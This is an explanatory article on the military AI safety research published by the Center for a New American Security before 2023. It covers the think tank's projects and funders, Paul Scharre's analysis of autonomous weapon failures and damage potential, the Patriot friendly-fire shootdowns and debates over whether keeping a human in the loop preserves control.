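# Military AI safety and stability research at the Center for a New American Security before 2023

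## What was this research, who wrote it and who paid for it?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that publishes research on US defense and foreign policy. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both former Defense Department officials, founded it in February 2007, and many of its staff have since moved in and out of government. Between 2014 and 2022, a small group of CNAS authors wrote about military uses of artificial intelligence. They covered weapons that pick their own targets, the accidents such weapons might cause, the pressure on rival states to field them too early, and the chance that they turn a crisis into a war. Nearly all of this work predates ChatGPT. It typically discusses missile batteries or armed drones and is usually written for defense officials.

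Under its own rules, CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its publications represent only their authors' views. This matters here because the authors focused on different questions. Robert Work, a former CNAS chief executive, wrote mainly about how the United States could fight and win with robotic systems, while Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, was mainly concerned with how those systems might fail.

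### The projects

The research began on January 22, 2014, when CNAS opened its 20YY Warfare Initiative, later the 20YY Future of Warfare Initiative, with *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, by Work and Shawn Brimley, the director of studies (CNAS 2014). They expected guided weapons to spread to many states and armed groups, making every military operation deadlier and costlier, while the cost of personnel and crewed aircraft shrank the US force. They predicted that planners would turn to unmanned systems and give them more and more autonomy. The "YY" in the title left the decade unspecified.

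Work became deputy secretary of defense later that year. CNAS has since called the report the intellectual foundation of his "third offset strategy", a Pentagon effort to regain a technological lead over China and Russia. The claim comes from a foreword in memory of Brimley, who died in January 2018, so it may overstate the report's influence.

Safety became part of this research with the Ethical Autonomy Project, which CNAS (2014) announced on October 28, 2014. Its directors were Ben FitzGerald, who ran the think tank's technology program, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre. According to The Cipher Brief's *Paul Scharre* profile, he had worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013 and played a leading role in setting policy on autonomous systems. The main product of that period was Directive 3000.09, the department's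 policy on autonomy in weapons. By the time the project began, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than fifty organizations, was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had also held a first round of talks in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

In the project's first paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) tried to settle what the argument was about. They followed it in March 2015 with a primer on "meaningful human control", a phrase then common in the debate over a ban. In April they and Kelley Sayler wrote another primer for delegates to the UN talks. The longest report of the series, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), sets aside law and ethics and deals only with whether people can keep such weapons under control.

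By 2017 the subject had widened from weapons to AI in general. Urwitz (2017) announced a new program on July 25 in *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*, with Scharre as its head and Gregory Allen as an adjunct fellow. The program's research agenda, listed on CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* page, covers shifts in power between states, changes in the character of conflict, crisis stability, the security side of AI safety, and the prospects for cooperation.

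Some of that vocabulary comes from Cold War strategy. Deterrence is the attempt to stop an adversary from attacking by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis would gain from striking first and neither is likely to escalate by mistake. A security dilemma arises when one state arms to protect itself and its neighbors, unable to tell whether it is preparing to attack, arm in response. All of them can end up less safe even if none has aggressive intent.

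Scharre's book *Army of None* and Richard Danzig's report *Technology Roulette*, both published in 2018, brought these concerns to more readers. Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote about how militaries lose control of the technologies they race to acquire.

On March 15 of the same year, CNAS (2018) launched a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security as part of the larger initiative. Its chairs were Work, who had by then left government, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Scharre was executive director and Horowitz research director, with Allen, Elsa Kania and Brendan McCord as the research team. Members included academics such as Missy Cummings of Duke and Ed Felten of Princeton, as well as Tom Arseneault of the arms maker BAE Systems, Shivon Zilis of Neuralink and OpenAI, and Amir Husain, whose AI company SparkCognition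 was a partner in the venture.

CNAS reshuffled the group in August 2021 (CNAS, 2021). Sarah Sewall of IQT, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, replaced Moore as co-chair, and Martijn Rasser replaced Scharre as executive director. Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Charina Chou of Google joined as members. Other members included Larry Schuette of Lockheed Martin and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whom the list places at Stanford. The *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)* closed in 2023. For five years, people from arms makers and AI companies had served on it alongside the researchers, starting well before most of Washington took an interest in the AI companies.

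The last project in the series was AI Safety and Stability, which CNAS (2022) started on August 17, 2022, across five of its research programs. CNAS planned to study how to prevent catastrophic AI failures, how the Defense Department could better assure itself that its systems are safe, and "compute governance", which means controlling AI through the chips it runs on. The project continues under the name *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*.

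The table lists the eleven main publications. Scharre wrote or co-wrote eight of them and Horowitz four, so CNAS research on this subject is largely the work of two people and their collaborators.

| Date | Author | Title | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Work and Brimley | *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* | Unmanned and autonomous systems will take a central role in war, and the United States should prepare despite tight budgets |
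| February 2015 | Scharre and Horowitz | *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* | "Autonomous" means little until one says which task the machine performs and what the person can still do |
| March 2015 | Horowitz and Scharre | *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* | People should make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons |
| April 2015 | Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler | *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* | Diplomats need a shared account of the technology before they can negotiate about it |
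| February 2016 | Scharre | *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* | A failing autonomous weapon can do far more damage than one that waits for human approval |
| 2018 | Scharre | *Army of None* | Human judgment should keep a place in decisions to kill, even as machines take over more of war |
| 2018 | Danzig | *Technology Roulette* | The pursuit of technological superiority brings its own risks of accident and loss of control |
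| January 2021 | Horowitz and Scharre | *AI and International Stability* | Rivals share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war and can build modest measures on it |
| April 2021 | Work | *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* | Seven principles would let forces use autonomy and preserve human responsibility |
| 2021 | Scharre | *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* | Military AI is not an arms race in the strict sense, but competition could still push states to field unsafe systems |
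| October 2022 | Scharre and Megan Lamberth | *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* | Limits on some military uses of AI are possible, though many would be hard to verify |

### Who paid

Three foundations paid for most of the work whose funding is on record. The MacArthur Foundation funded the Ethical Autonomy Project. Its *Center for a New American Security* page lists the grant, and the 2015 introduction and the 2016 report both thank the foundation. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* page gives the dates and purposes of its grants but not the amounts. The third funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and took an early interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Its grants are listed on its own pages, beginning with *Center for a New American Security*,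 and on those of the couple's foundation, such as Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security*.

| Awarded | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MacArthur Foundation | $100,000 over two years | The project on autonomous weapons |
| September 2015 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | No amount given | Disruptive technologies and US–Russian strategic stability |
| August 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $260,000 | Danzig's manuscript, a workshop and about four speeches to military and intelligence officials |
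| September 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $400,352 | Danzig's further outreach, in the United States and abroad |
| September 2018 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | No amount given | AI and international security, including the building of a research field |
| October 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $116,744 | Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| September 2021 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | No amount given | Unofficial talks among experts from nuclear-armed states, to draft agreements on military AI |
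| September 2021 | Good Ventures | $101,187 over 18 months | A working group of US, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures |
| July 2022 | Good Ventures | $5,149,398 over three years, after an update in April 2024 | AI policy and governance |

The two grants of September 2021 run for the same 18 months and describe much the same talks, so the funders probably shared the cost. Open Philanthropy also made a planning grant of $24,350, and after the 2022 grant it recommended a renewal of $8,324,325.

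MacArthur's $100,000 was about 3 percent of the $3.41 million in its twelve listed grants to CNAS between 2008 and 2020. Most of the rest went to nuclear proliferation, Korea and Asian security. Open Philanthropy's four dated grants before 2022 add up to about $878,000. Its July 2022 grant, which it first put at $4,816,710, was more than five times that total, but ten of the eleven works in the publication table had already appeared by then. The 2022 grant therefore cannot explain the arguments of those earlier works, though it may well explain why CNAS kept going and moved toward advanced AI afterwards.

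Open Philanthropy seems to have influenced the research under the earlier grants by choosing whom to fund. It said it funded Danzig mainly because it already agreed with him, in particular that national security officials should think more about accidents with sophisticated technology. It also valued his standing among those officials. He had drafted the manuscript before the grant, which paid him to revise and publish it.

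Money from arms makers and governments is harder to trace to particular reports, because the donor list CNAS publishes each year groups donors by size of gift, without giving exact sums or matching donors with projects. In the year to September 2023, the top band, $500,000 and above, contained Northrop Grumman, Open Philanthropy, an office of the US Air Force and the Schwab Charitable Fund. Lockheed Martin, RTX, Microsoft, Meta and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. The Japanese embassy gave more than any of these five. InfluenceWatch's copy of the fiscal 2020 list has Northrop Grumman and the State Department in the top band. It also includes the office of the under secretary of defense for policy, where Scharre once worked.

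Critics outside CNAS have added up its funding. Responsible Statecraft (2020) counted at least $8,946,000 from the US government and defense contractors between 2014 and 2019, over $7 million of it from the contractors. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) cites a Center for International Policy review of fifty think tanks, which found that CNAS took more contractor money over those years than any other. The same writer had also co-written a study for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, which found CNAS papers that favored donors without naming them. One paper recommended that the military spend tens of billions of dollars on more B-21 bombers, which Northrop Grumman builds. CNAS responded by pointing to its public donor list and its policy on intellectual independence.

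The article is an opinion piece by declared opponents of the CNAS worldview, but it is right that a reader of the B-21 paper would have had to look up the connection elsewhere. The complaint fits the autonomy papers less well. They name their funder on the opening pages, and a report warning that weapons could turn on friendly troops is unlikely to help the companies that might sell them. *20YY* is more awkward, because it told the Pentagon to prepare for a kind of war in which several donors had products to sell. That overlap doesn't prove that anyone paid for the conclusion, but it does mean that companies stood to profit from CNAS's enthusiasm for robotic weapons in a way they did not from its warnings.

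### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre and Horowitz sort machines by what a person can do while the machine is working, and the later CNAS papers keep their scheme.

In **semi-autonomous** operation, with a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task and then waits for approval before it continues. For example, a computer may download an update and wait for its owner to click "install". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen or approved. An early example was the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 meters, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the propeller noise of the ship the crew had aimed it at.

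**Supervised autonomous** operation puts the human "on the loop", meaning the machine keeps going by itself unless a person steps in, as a car's adaptive cruise control does while the driver watches the road. The US Aegis and Patriot air defense systems have modes like this, in which they fire at incoming missiles by preset rules and the crew can halt them. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such defenses or were developing them in 2015. The defenses work this way because a crew that had to approve every shot would be too slow.

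In **fully autonomous** operation, the human is "out of the loop" and cannot supervise or intervene in time. Scharre's everyday example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns whether it worked only after coming home. The military example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into enemy radars that nobody has individually selected. In 2015, the two authors could find no other weapon of this type in service.

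None of this depends on how intelligent the machine is. People use the word "autonomous" for the degree of human control, the complexity of the machine and the kind of task it performs. The 2015 paper separates these because each can change without the others. A land mine is little more than a switch, yet once armed it acts without human supervision. A toaster is about as simple and just as unsupervised, but its task is harmless. A self-driving car is far more complex than either and still goes where its passenger tells it to go. Anyone who ranked weapons by sophistication would worry about a smart missile that homes more accurately on a target a pilot has chosen, and might overlook the mine.

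Scharre and Horowitz's scheme is useful, but they also drew a contestable conclusion from it. They held that a definition of "autonomous weapon" that covers large numbers of existing arms is almost certainly wrong, since the public is concerned about future weapons. This suits armed forces with large stocks of guided missiles, and some critics, including the physicist Mark Gubrud, were already objecting to the newest of these. An air-to-air missile that finds its target after launch is hard to classify. The pilot sees only sensor data, fires toward a point in the sky, and cannot call the missile back; it then turns on its seeker and chases whatever fits its parameters. Scharre and Horowitz call this semi-autonomous because the pilot's tactics ensure that only the intended aircraft are in view when the seeker turns on. A similar missile with more time to search a wider area would be an autonomous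 weapon. The classification therefore depends on how a crew uses the missile as well as on how engineers built it, and an inspector could not determine it from the hardware alone.

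## Why did Scharre expect autonomous weapons to fail in more dangerous ways?

In his 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre allows that machines may make fewer mistakes than people, but he worries about what happens after a mistake. An autonomous weapon can keep repeating it until somebody stops the weapon or it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software may be repeating it too.

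Scharre grants supporters of autonomous weapons two assumptions, that the weapon does its job under most conditions and that a commander could use it lawfully, at least where there are no civilians, such as under the sea. He then asks how much riskier it is than an equivalent weapon that waits for a person's approval. People who expect software to be better than any gunner at telling a tank from a school bus can accept both assumptions, but they still have to address this risk.

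### How much harm can a failing weapon do?

For Scharre, a system fails whenever it stops behaving as its operator intends. The cause may be a broken part, a bug, a hacker or the operator's misunderstanding. A machine can also fail while following its program exactly, if it meets a situation its programmers never imagined. In weapons, the failure that concerns him is an unintended engagement, Directive 3000.09's term for a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The victims might be civilians, friendly troops or, in a crisis short of war, the crew of a foreign radar.

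The Pentagon wrote the directive to make such failures both rarer and less harmful, as the United States told other governments at the UN talks in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). Better testing and training mostly make failures rarer. Scharre concentrates on the harm, which he measures by damage potential, the damage a failing system can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself.

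Damage potential depends partly on inherent hazard, the harm the machine could cause by doing its task wrong in a particular place. A self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser, and one that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only radars.

The damage also depends on how long the failure goes uncorrected. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can withhold the next approval. The operator of a supervised weapon first has to notice the problem, work out what it is and get a command through, while the weapon keeps firing. Nobody can correct a fully autonomous weapon until its mission ends. How fast a weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel then determine how much damage it can do in that time.

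Scharre wants militaries to work out a weapon's aggregate damage potential, the harm that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together, before they field it. He gives no formula, but his definitions imply a rough ceiling on the number of wrong engagements. A failing weapon can't hit more wrong targets than it has rounds, or than its rate of fire allows before someone intervenes. A hypothetical gun that carries 20 rounds and engages a target every ten seconds could make about three wrong engagements if the operator needs 30 seconds to shut it down, and 20 if nobody can intervene. Fifty such guns with the same fault and no one to stop them could make 1,000.

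### Four ways to attack a radar

To show how much this matters, Scharre compares four weapons that target enemy radars. The US HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy are real. The other two are hypothetical drones that would carry HARM-like missiles and fly home afterwards. He supposes that all four use the same seeker and targeting software.

| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Time available to find a wrong target | Most wrong targets per launch | What the operator can still do |
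|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM (semi-autonomous) | The crew that fires it | At most about 4.5 minutes of flight | One | Fire no more missiles |
| Harpy (fully autonomous) | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, though those in the air may be beyond recall |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote operator, target by target | The short flight of each missile it fires | One per approval | Refuse the next approval |
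| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Nothing until it returns or runs out |

Software that mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one is more dangerous in a Harpy than in a HARM. The HARM can barely search, so its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. It will attack the friendly radar only if that radar is within the seeker's narrow view during the few moments when the seeker is on. A Harpy stays in the air more than thirty times as long and covers a wide area, so it has many more chances to find the friendly radar. The damage is still limited because the Harpy destroys itself when it attacks.

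The semi-autonomous drone can also roam for hours, but it sends target data, possibly with a picture, to an operator and waits for approval. An operator who has approved one bad strike can refuse the next. The fully autonomous version would attack the friendly radar and then search for others like it, potentially across thousands of miles.

The people who launch these weapons also make different decisions. A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar is in the middle of a town, while a Harpy crew can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable. Because a drone comes back, a commander might send one on patrol before any fighting has begun, and its software could then start the fighting.

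HARM and Harpy differ in endurance as well as in who picks the target, so the two drones, which differ only in the approval step, make a cleaner comparison. But neither drone exists, and the safer, semi-autonomous one needs a radio link that any capable enemy will try to jam. Scharre replies that the link needs to carry very little data and reach only a person in a nearby aircraft. If this engineering claim is wrong, the semi-autonomous drone will be useless where an air force most wants it.

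### Why not test until the faults are gone?

A weapon's potential for damage matters much more if engineers can't find every fault in advance, and Scharre thinks they can't, partly because modern weapons contain so much software. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most presumably harmless. NASA did eliminate the errors in its space shuttle code, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and teams of engineers to check them.

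Other faults appear only when a system is used in the real world. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. Everybody knew where the line was, but testers had not discovered how crossing it would affect the software. With neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, even the designers may not know where the errors are. Scharre describes image classifiers that recognized ordinary objects about as well as people do, yet labeled patterns resembling television static as animals or other things with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A human operator could hardly have predicted that these images would fool the classifiers.

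Scharre's larger reason comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, even if competent people design and run them. Complexity means that parts with no obvious connection can affect one another, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone has time to think.

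The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps came on, but somebody had left a valve in their pipework closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened automatically and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds by Scharre's account. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Any one of these faults would have been easy to fix, but nobody had thought of them occurring together.

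Weapons also face enemies who will deliberately look for faults, a problem power plants mostly lack. Enemies may break into the software or send it false signals. They can also learn how a weapon behaves and exploit that behavior, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking. He suspects it may have played some part in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

In normal accident theory, accidents are "inevitable" only in the sense that anything with a probability above zero will eventually happen. The theory can't predict whether that will take a month or a century. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which run on much the same code, so it can't by itself show that autonomous weapons are more dangerous. That argument also depends on damage potential, because if both kinds of weapon will have accidents, a military should prefer the kind whose accidents stay small. Scharre connects the theory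 to damage potential through coupling. When a person has to approve each shot, there is a gap between engagements in which somebody may notice that the last one was a mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre's military example is the US Army's Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For parts of the story he relies on John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when CNAS published Hawley's own account, *Patriot Wars*, in 2017.

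On March 24, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, the sort that homes in on radars. An electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft should have caught the error, but it worked badly, as it had in many exercises. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the system. The battery still needed a person's approval to fire, but its operator believed the software and approved the launch. The missile killed the Tornado's crew. An internal Army investigation blamed a habit among Patriot crews of "trusting the system without question", which researchers call automation bias.

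A day later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, without killing anyone.

By April 2 the Army was keeping its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. That day a battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and the operator switched the system to "ready" in case it had to fire. The track was false, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator either didn't know or had forgotten that the battery was in auto-fire mode, so switching to "ready" made it launch a missile, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Scharre, investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft, though its seeker may have just detected the jet nearby.

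Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organization that works for the US government, tells the second story differently. In *Redefining Human Control*, which CNA (2018) published in March, he writes that the Patriot tracked the F/A-18 itself, not a phantom missile, and classified it as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending. An early warning aircraft was tracking the same jet and reporting it as friendly. The operator switched the battery to its operating mode without checking the track, and it fired a few seconds later. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report published that August, Lewis (2018) writes that the operator approved a target the system had recommended.

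The disagreement affects what the case can prove. In Scharre's account, several odd events coincided, as at Three Mile Island. If Lewis is right, the software mistook a friendly jet for a missile and a person accepted the error, nine days after the same thing had happened to the Tornado. The second shootdown then looks more like a known problem the Army had failed to contain than an unforeseeable accident. Scharre also writes that humans were "in the loop" both times. But a battery in auto-fire mode doesn't wait for approval of each target, so by his own definitions the second crew was only "on the loop".

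### What a one-in-10,000 error rate means

Patriots fired 11 times in that campaign, so the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of all engagements, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. The error rate was far lower as a share of all the chances Patriots had to fire on a friendly aircraft by mistake. With 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, there would have been about 2.5 million such chances if every sortie had passed every battery. Most sorties came nowhere near most batteries, but the Defense Science Board also put the possible encounters in the millions. On that count, the error rate was roughly one in a million.

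Scharre uses the large number of encounters to warn against safety rates that merely sound good. A commander who hears that a weapon is 99.99 percent safe will probably agree to use it. That rate means one error in 10,000 encounters, and over a million encounters the sum is simple:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 errors

Over several million encounters, as in Iraq, a weapon that tests as "99.99 percent safe" would make hundreds of errors, about a hundred times as many as the Patriot did.

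Error rates low enough to be acceptable are also very hard to confirm. By a standard statistical rule, a tester needs about three million trials in a row without an error to be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below one in a million. Without such data people rely on judgment, and Scharre quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on NASA, where engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at around 1 in 100 flights, while managers said 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*, so the engineers' estimate seems to have been closer.

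### One flaw in a thousand weapons

The calculation above treats each encounter as independent. But copies of the same software share the same flaws, so they can all fail in the same way. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut the main power and the tsunami it caused then flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. The plant could have coped with an earthquake, a flood or a power cut alone, but not with all three together.

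Scharre argues that people are more varied than autonomous weapons. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of soldiers along a front are very unlikely to make the same one at once.

This example uses invented numbers. Two forces each have 1,000 weapons. On a given day, every weapon meets the same confusing situation and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing at a friendly aircraft. In one force, a different person controls each weapon, and the operators err independently. In the other, every weapon runs the same program, so either all of them make the mistake or none do.

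| | 1,000 independent operators | 1,000 copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong shots | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong shots | About 37 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The average is the same in both forces, but at worst the operators would take a handful of wrong shots, while the program could cause the loss of everything within range. The program would typically go years without an error, whereas the human force would shoot at a friendly aircraft on most days, so anyone who compared their records before the program failed would choose the program.

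Real forces fall somewhere between these columns. Identical weapons in different places encounter different conditions, so they will rarely all fail together. Human errors are not fully independent either, because soldiers share training, orders and false intelligence. The Army's complaint about the Patriot crews was that many of them had the same bad habit. A shared flaw is also easier to repair, because one software update can reach every weapon. But an enemy who discovers the flaw can wait to exploit it until it will do the most damage, and then the 1 in 1,000 figure no longer applies.

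Following Perrow, Scharre asks militaries to weigh an autonomous weapon's worst case against what they would lose by doing without it. He does not conclude that they should give up autonomy altogether. By that test he accepts supervised defenses against missile salvos, where speed is essential and the crew can physically switch the machine off. He is less sure that anyone needs fully autonomous weapons for attack. He sees hardly any use for autonomous weapons that target people, since attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to decide whether to fire.

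### Could a careful military avoid these failures?

Some organizations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Scholars call them high-reliability organizations, and they are an obvious objection to Perrow's pessimism. Scharre discusses the best military example, the US Navy's submarine force. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE program, which imposes strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 more submarines by October 2003, when an admiral described the program to Congress, but it lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which it had never certified under SUBSAFE.

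Scharre accepts the US submarine force's safety record but doubts that others could match it. Submariners are a small, unusually disciplined community. Other parts of the US military don't work that way, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He points out that even nuclear weapons don't always get such care. In 2007, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six of them without the crew's knowledge. Autonomous weapons would probably be handled less carefully, because they seem less dangerous and because many more states could own them.

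This is a good argument against expecting every military to manage autonomous weapons safely. It is weaker against one navy that wants to use one type of weapon under SUBSAFE-like rules, and Scharre's statement that wider application would be "effectively impossible" is a prediction about institutions based on only a few examples. He could have said more about the enemy. Submarine builders know what pressure a hull must withstand at a given depth, while the makers of an autonomous weapon have to prepare for people who will study it for weaknesses.

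### Are human decisions any safer?

The best-known study that seems to contradict Scharre is by Lewis, who reviewed common fears about military AI and judged the real risk, in terms of civilian deaths and friendly fire, to be low. But Scharre's argument doesn't depend on any of the fears Lewis reviewed, which were that AI would destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are inherently illegal, that nobody would be accountable for what they do, and that they can't tell soldiers from civilians.

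The dangers that Lewis does take seriously are largely the ones that worry Scharre. A weapon that operates out of contact gives people fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding, and there may be no operator to override it. Existing test methods suit machines that always respond in the same way, but a learning system may change after its test. Operators trust such systems too much, as they did with the Patriot. Lewis thinks militaries can reduce these risks with better testing, training and planning, and he is more hopeful about this than Scharre.

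They differ more over how well people do. Lewis's work for CNA draws on US operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, where people made the decisions. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which troops deliberately fire at civilians they mistake for fighters. In Iraq in 2003, 19 of 109 US casualties came from friendly fire. In May 2011, a US attack in Kunar province killed one girl and wounded four others who were cutting grass with sickles on a ridge. Soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week had seen figures moving rocks there, one of them with what looked like a weapon slung on the back.

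Scharre's account of the battle of Nasiriyah on March 23, 2003, is particularly awkward for his argument. A Marine company called in air support without knowing where its sister company was, and the A-10 pilots were told that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. The pilots then attacked the sister company at least eight times over about 20 minutes, killing at least 10 Marines. Human decisions did not make the attacks independent of one another, because everyone was relying on the same false information. The attacks did end, though, when somebody began to suspect the truth.

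CNA recommends making more decisions in advance, away from the pressure of combat. After 2009, NATO-led forces in Afghanistan put more effort into learning beforehand what normal civilian life looked like in an area and into placing troops so that they would need less artillery and fewer bombs. They then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. Lewis concludes that governments should focus less on whether a person or a machine fires the weapon and more on outcomes. They should compare how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people, starting in settings such as air defense, where targets are easy to tell apart. He suggests that if the autonomous weapon does better, the law of war may even favor using it.

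The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a related argument in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in August 2015. He wrote that a ban was premature because robots could reduce civilian casualties. Soldiers shoot people they should not out of fear and anger, which robots don't feel, and robots don't need to shoot first to save themselves. Scharre cites the article and doesn't dispute that people commit atrocities as well as errors.

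Arkin and Lewis could both be right about average performance without refuting Scharre. In the illustration above, the thousand operators and the thousand copies of the program have the same error rate, so a comparison of the kind Lewis proposes would rate them equally. It would favor the program if the program's error rate were slightly lower, and it would not reveal that every weapon fails on the same one day in a thousand. The comparison does show how bad the human alternative can be. A military that rejects a weapon because of its worst case may be accepting more deaths in ordinary fighting, and Scharre doesn't try to say how many more would be too many.

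The wars since 2022 have not settled whether Scharre was right. Both sides in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of attack drones, but pilots steer most of the small ones, and when software takes over for the final approach, it usually follows a target the pilot chose. Most long-range drones fly to coordinates set in advance. These weapons are more like the HARM than the drone Scharre feared. They are semi-autonomous by CNAS's definitions, and each can hit only one wrong target because it destroys itself on impact.

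A closer parallel to the Patriot shootdowns occurred over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024. US Central Command acknowledged that the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which carries the Aegis air defense system, had mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Both aviators survived. As in Iraq 21 years earlier, a trained crew with a highly automated system had fired on its own side, much as one would expect from normal accident theory. But people were still making the decisions on the *Gettysburg*, so the incident supports Lewis's point about human error at least as well as Scharre's. Scharre specifically feared that many reusable weapons choosing their own targets could fail together, and the fighting in Ukraine and the Red Sea has done little to test that.

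## Could a human in the loop keep control?

Scharre's preference for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the person who approves each shot. If that person approves whatever the machine proposes, the weapon can do about as much damage as one that fires without approval. In 2016, Scharre called the approval step a natural fail-safe, a safeguard that limits the damage when something else fails. But Danzig wrote in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that keeping humans in the loop "appears on inspection to be of little and declining benefit". By then Scharre was running the CNAS technology program, and he hosted CNAS's launch of Danzig's report.

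### Three jobs for one operator

Scharre divides the operator's work into three roles. The essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. The moral agent judges whether destroying the target is worth the harm it may cause. The fail-safe halts or redirects the weapon if it malfunctions or if circumstances change.

His example comes from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On April 17, 1999, two American F-15E jets went after a mobile early warning radar in Serbia. Their weapon had an infrared camera in its nose, and an officer in the jet flew it to the target by remote control. The crew launched it at coordinates their operations center had given them, before they could see a radar there. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several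 hundred meters away. The tape later clearly showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

The officer filled all three roles, but engineers can separate them. A GPS-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but if its crew can still see the target and call off the attack, they remain moral agents and fail-safes. An airliner's autopilot does most of the flying, so the pilots serve largely as fail-safes. Scharre expects machines to take over more of the essential operator's work, and often to do it better. He thinks the moral agent and fail-safe roles will be much harder to automate.

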